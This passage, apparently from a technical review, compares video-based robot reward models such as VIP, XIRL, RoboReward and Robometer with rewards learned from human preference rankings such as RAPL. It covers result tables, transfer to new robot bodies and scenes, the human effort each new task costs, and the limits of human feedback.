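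Two tests on recordings from unfamiliar scenes show the effect of adding comparisons. The model had to put the frames of successful attempts in order, and to rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. Both tests are scored by correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Training | Order of frames | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
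| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The model trained on progress alone was excellent at ordering frames but poor at telling a good attempt from a bad one, which is the ability a robot in training needs. Many progress methods report how well they order the frames of successful videos, and this table is a reason to give that measure little weight.

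Both models have been used to train real robots. With *RoboReward*, an arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person judged each attempt instead, the rates reached 75% and 90%. That is a difference of 7 successes in 40 trials, which could be chance, and the person had to make at least 86 judgements per task. In a different setup, *Robometer* raised success on a simple task from 20% to 85%, while *RoboReward* raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, success reached 70% with *Robometer* but stayed at 20% with *RoboReward*, which often gave full marks for picking up the wrong object. *Robometer*'s training includes clips of the wrong task, but the wrong-drawer experiments showed that it still didn't distinguish one drawer from another.

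### The same task, with and without human choices

The main experiments on VIP, the ICVF, V-PTR, ViVa and InFOM include no reward trained on human preferences. The direct evidence comes from experiments on other video methods.

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, used the block-pushing table on which Ghosh and colleagues had tested the ICVF. Their video method, XIRL, trains an encoder to line up frames that show the same stage of the task in different videos. As in VIP, the reward depends on the distance to a goal embedding, which XIRL computes by averaging the embeddings of the videos' last frames. The preference method uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward to choices between videos. Mattson and colleagues trained each method on three of the four bodies, then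 used the learned reward to train the fourth.

When every video showed a success, XIRL beat the preference method and even the true reward, which changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone. The preference method did far better than XIRL when the videos were a mixture, with agents delivering anything from no blocks to all of them. XIRL's agents then failed to get a single block near the zone, even though the researchers gave XIRL correct goal images. The preference method, trained on 5,000 choices about the mixed videos, still did worse than XIRL trained on videos of successes only. Its agents learned to push as many blocks as they could in one sweep and had little incentive to go back for a third.

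Rating each video once worked almost as well as the 5,000 choices and required fewer judgements. Mattson and colleagues used the ratings to sort the 600 mixed videos into 18 groups by quality, then lined up frames only within each group. Both the ratings and the choices came from the true reward, so no person was involved. The comparison also shows that XIRL's "unsupervised" training requires some supervision, since someone has to make sure that every video shows a success.

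A reward's test score doesn't always predict how well it trains an agent. Lee and colleagues found in simulation that more accurate reward models trained better robots, with a correlation of 0.83. But in Mattson and colleagues' experiment, the preference reward ranked unseen attempts slightly better than XIRL did with good videos, yet trained a worse agent. The reward learned from grouped videos ranked them less accurately than XIRL did with mixed videos, but trained a much better agent. A reward can rank finished attempts well without guiding an untrained agent toward its next step.

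Tian and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on a real robot arm. A user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, place a fork in a bowl without touching its tines, and pick up a bag of chips by the edge. The robot could already do these tasks, but often in ways the user disliked. In their method, RAPL, the user ranks clips in threes, and these rankings train an image encoder to place the best clip nearer to the second than to the worst. The reward for a new attempt is how closely its frames match those of a preferred video in the encoder's embedding space. RAPL trained the encoder on 20 rankings, then automatically ranked 200 more sets of clips to train the robot's policy.

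The table gives the percentage of attempts that the user approved of, with 15 attempts per task.

| Source of the rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Video only: lined-up frames | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Video only: R3M | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Video only: masked-image encoder | 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Bradley–Terry reward, 20 human rankings | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Bradley–Terry reward, 60 human rankings | 70 | 40 | 40 |
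| RAPL, 20 human rankings | 80 | 50 | 70 |
| 100 human rankings, used directly | 70 | 70 | 60 |

With 20 rankings, an ordinary preference model did not improve the robot's performance and did worse than two of the three video methods. With 60, it beat the video methods on average, but by so few trials that the difference might be luck. RAPL's lead over the video methods is too large for luck to explain. Human choices were worth more than video here, but only when they were used to correct an already trained visual encoder rather than to learn a whole reward from scratch.

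The simulated experiments explain part of the failure. An ordinary preference model trained on 150 rankings relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL's encoder relied on the objects and the goal. With 300 rankings, the preference model began to rely more on the objects.

The methods this reference follows most closely have been compared only indirectly. TimeRewarder and VOTP were both tested on Meta-World's drawer task. TimeRewarder was nearly perfect on nine of its ten tasks, and VOTP opened the drawer in 71% of attempts. But TimeRewarder had successful videos, a success signal and online practice, while VOTP had ten scripted choices and a fixed set of recordings with actions. Even with the true reward, training on those recordings reached only 83%. The gap therefore reflects online practice at least as much as the source of the reward.

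### What a new task costs

A goal image takes the least human effort to specify a single task, and a written instruction to a large reward model takes about as little. Ten or twenty choices take less than an hour at the pace that Tian and colleagues report, assuming an eight-hour working day. None of these figures covers all the human work, and the 20 choices are the last and smallest part of it. RAPL's robot started from 100 demonstrations per task and VOTP's from 50 attempts, and both reward methods need clips of the robot that are worth comparing.

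Choices also have an advantage when the task stays the same and only the manner changes. For example, a user who wants a cup-lifting robot to hold cups by the handle can't easily specify that with a goal image for VIP, because the final picture may look the same however the robot held the cup on the way.

### New bodies and new scenes

Evidence is mixed on whether video methods transfer better, as their broader training data might suggest. In a simulated task where the user wanted two objects pushed together, Tian and colleagues trained rewards on one model of robot arm and used them on another. RAPL's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.59 to 0.47, and the ordinary preference model's fell from 0.38 to 0.31. R3M, which was trained on human video, had a correlation of 0.03 on the first arm and −0.14 on the second. It had little to transfer because nothing in its training concerned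 whether objects move together.

RAPL's success may not generalize well. Mattson and colleagues tried a simplified version that learned from ranked triplets but used a plain distance between embeddings. With mixed videos of three bodies, it did about as badly as a simple classifier of goal images. They suspect that the mixed data or the simpler distance caused the poor result.

The large models' accuracy is also uneven. *RoboReward*'s larger version was off by 0.67 points on average, but by 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot. V-PTR's video features needed a lot of robot data to be of any use on a real arm.

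### What people want and the clips don't show

The clearest case for human choices is a simulated task in which the user wants an object pushed across a table to a goal without entering a forbidden zone. An encoder trained on 500 demonstrations to line up frames gave high rewards to attempts that cut through the zone, because they got closer to the goal. RAPL, using 150 rankings from a simulated user, gave lower rewards to attempts that entered the zone. A robot trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 80% of the time, about as often as one trained on the true reward.

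But human feedback captures only what people were asked to judge. Raters for *RoboReward*'s data scored how well the robot had carried out the instruction, and the scale that Lee and colleagues use refers only to the final state, so a robot that opens the drawer and breaks a mug can still deserve a 5. *Robometer* has no way to flag dangerous states, and no camera-based model can detect how hard a gripper is squeezing until the object visibly gives way. A person watching the same clip can't feel the grip either, but knows that squeezing the middle of a bag crushes the chips, and their label adds that knowledge to what the video shows.

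Users can also only object to failures that appear in the clips. If the robot breaks a mug in 2% of its attempts, ten random pairs of clips have a 67% chance of showing no broken mug, and twenty pairs have a 45% chance. No method of spreading the choices can recover the missing objection. Recordings from other laboratories may not fill the gap. Tian and colleagues point out in a 2026 position paper that failures are costly to collect and that robotics groups often filter them out or withhold them.

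The studies also make human feedback look more reliable than it would be with real users. Most of the choices come from a script, whereas real users get tired, miss details and change their minds. *What Matters to You?* (2023), the first paper on RAPL, used only simulated feedback and left noisy answers and the preferences of several people to future work. In the later tests on a real arm, an end-user supplied the rankings and then graded the results, so these tests show that the robot can learn to satisfy the person who trained it. In a shared kitchen, one person may want the drawer opened quickly and another quietly. If their choices are combined in one Bradley–Terry model, they partly cancel out, and the robot learns a compromise that neither person chose.
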